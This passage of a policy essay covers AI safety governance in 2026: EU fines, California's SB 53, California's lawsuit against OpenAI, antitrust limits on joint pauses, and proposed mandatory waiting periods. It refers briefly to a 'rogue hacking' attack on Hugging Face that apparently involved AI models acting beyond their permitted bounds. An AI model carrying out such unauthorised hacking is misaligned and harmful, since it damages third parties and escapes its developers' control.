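Outside pressure has been intense since July, but nobody knows whether it will last. American smokers' alarm over the Surgeon General's report faded within weeks. AI companies also face pressure that cigarette makers and oil companies largely did not, from scarce researchers who care how their employer behaves. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.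 Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because it helps them get hired.

### Laws behind the promises

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. But the EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

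California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, or pay up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary frameworks some legal force, but because companies write their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. If the two differ, the state can enforce only the SB 53 document. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

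General law may prove stronger. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

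The suit also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI, so the court-ordered changes would matter far more.

If Bonta wins on deception, a court will have held an AI company liable for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. But a company that has made no promises is hard to accuse of breaking one, so this kind of enforcement could lead cautious lawyers to cut safety pledges from company documents. Asset managers drew a similar lesson when states used their climate alliance against them.

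### Slowing down together

A company loses much less by pausing if its rivals pause too. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, but warns that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.

Antitrust law makes some safety agreements between AI companies risky. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Sharing test methods and warnings carries little antitrust risk because it does not limit what anyone sells. An agreement to delay better models would limit what companies sell, and customers might pay more for older models in the meantime. Texas and its allies make much the same argument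 about coal.

The companies have so far slowed down separately, which is legally safer but lets rivals catch up, as they can during Anthropic's six weeks. OpenAI has asked for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. The accord, which has White House support, commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards. But a one-page document without legal force cannot exempt them from antitrust law, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of the White House's position.

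A waiting period set by a regulator would avoid the problem. Amodei wants Congress to require developers at or near the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and to let the authorities extend the wait. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is testing on itself. The proposal suits Anthropic because a law would also bind its competitors, just as the 1970 ban on television advertising protected cigarette makers from one another. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Limiting the rules to the most advanced developers would spare most small firms, but they would still burden any newcomer close to catching up.

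### Preparing a law or delaying one

Supporters of voluntary commitments told Transformer in 2024 that such pledges are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. California's law supports this view, because it requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that several had already written voluntarily. Without those documents, legislators would have had less idea what to require. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their own pauses when they called for tighter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

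The opposite view starts from the fact that the 2023 commitments were a stopgap and that, more than three years later, Congress has passed no law to replace them. Chris Painter of METR said in 2024 that the industry would eventually need outside assessments "with teeth", and the accord still has none. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. In 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation in favour of what the president called "tremendous self-policing".

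The accord did not necessarily stop a law. The administration was already opposed to heavy regulation and might well have done nothing without the accord, which may even go further than what Washington would otherwise have asked for. American governments of the 1990s similarly turned to voluntary climate programmes when they could not get anything stronger. The government's interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and it is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies.

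So far the federal government has given up none of its powers in return for the companies' signatures, and the states have kept theirs. That could change if Congress passed a weak federal law that also barred the states from regulating frontier AI, as its 1960s cigarette laws limited what the FTC and the states could do about advertising. Amodei opposes such broad pre-emption and wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every rule.
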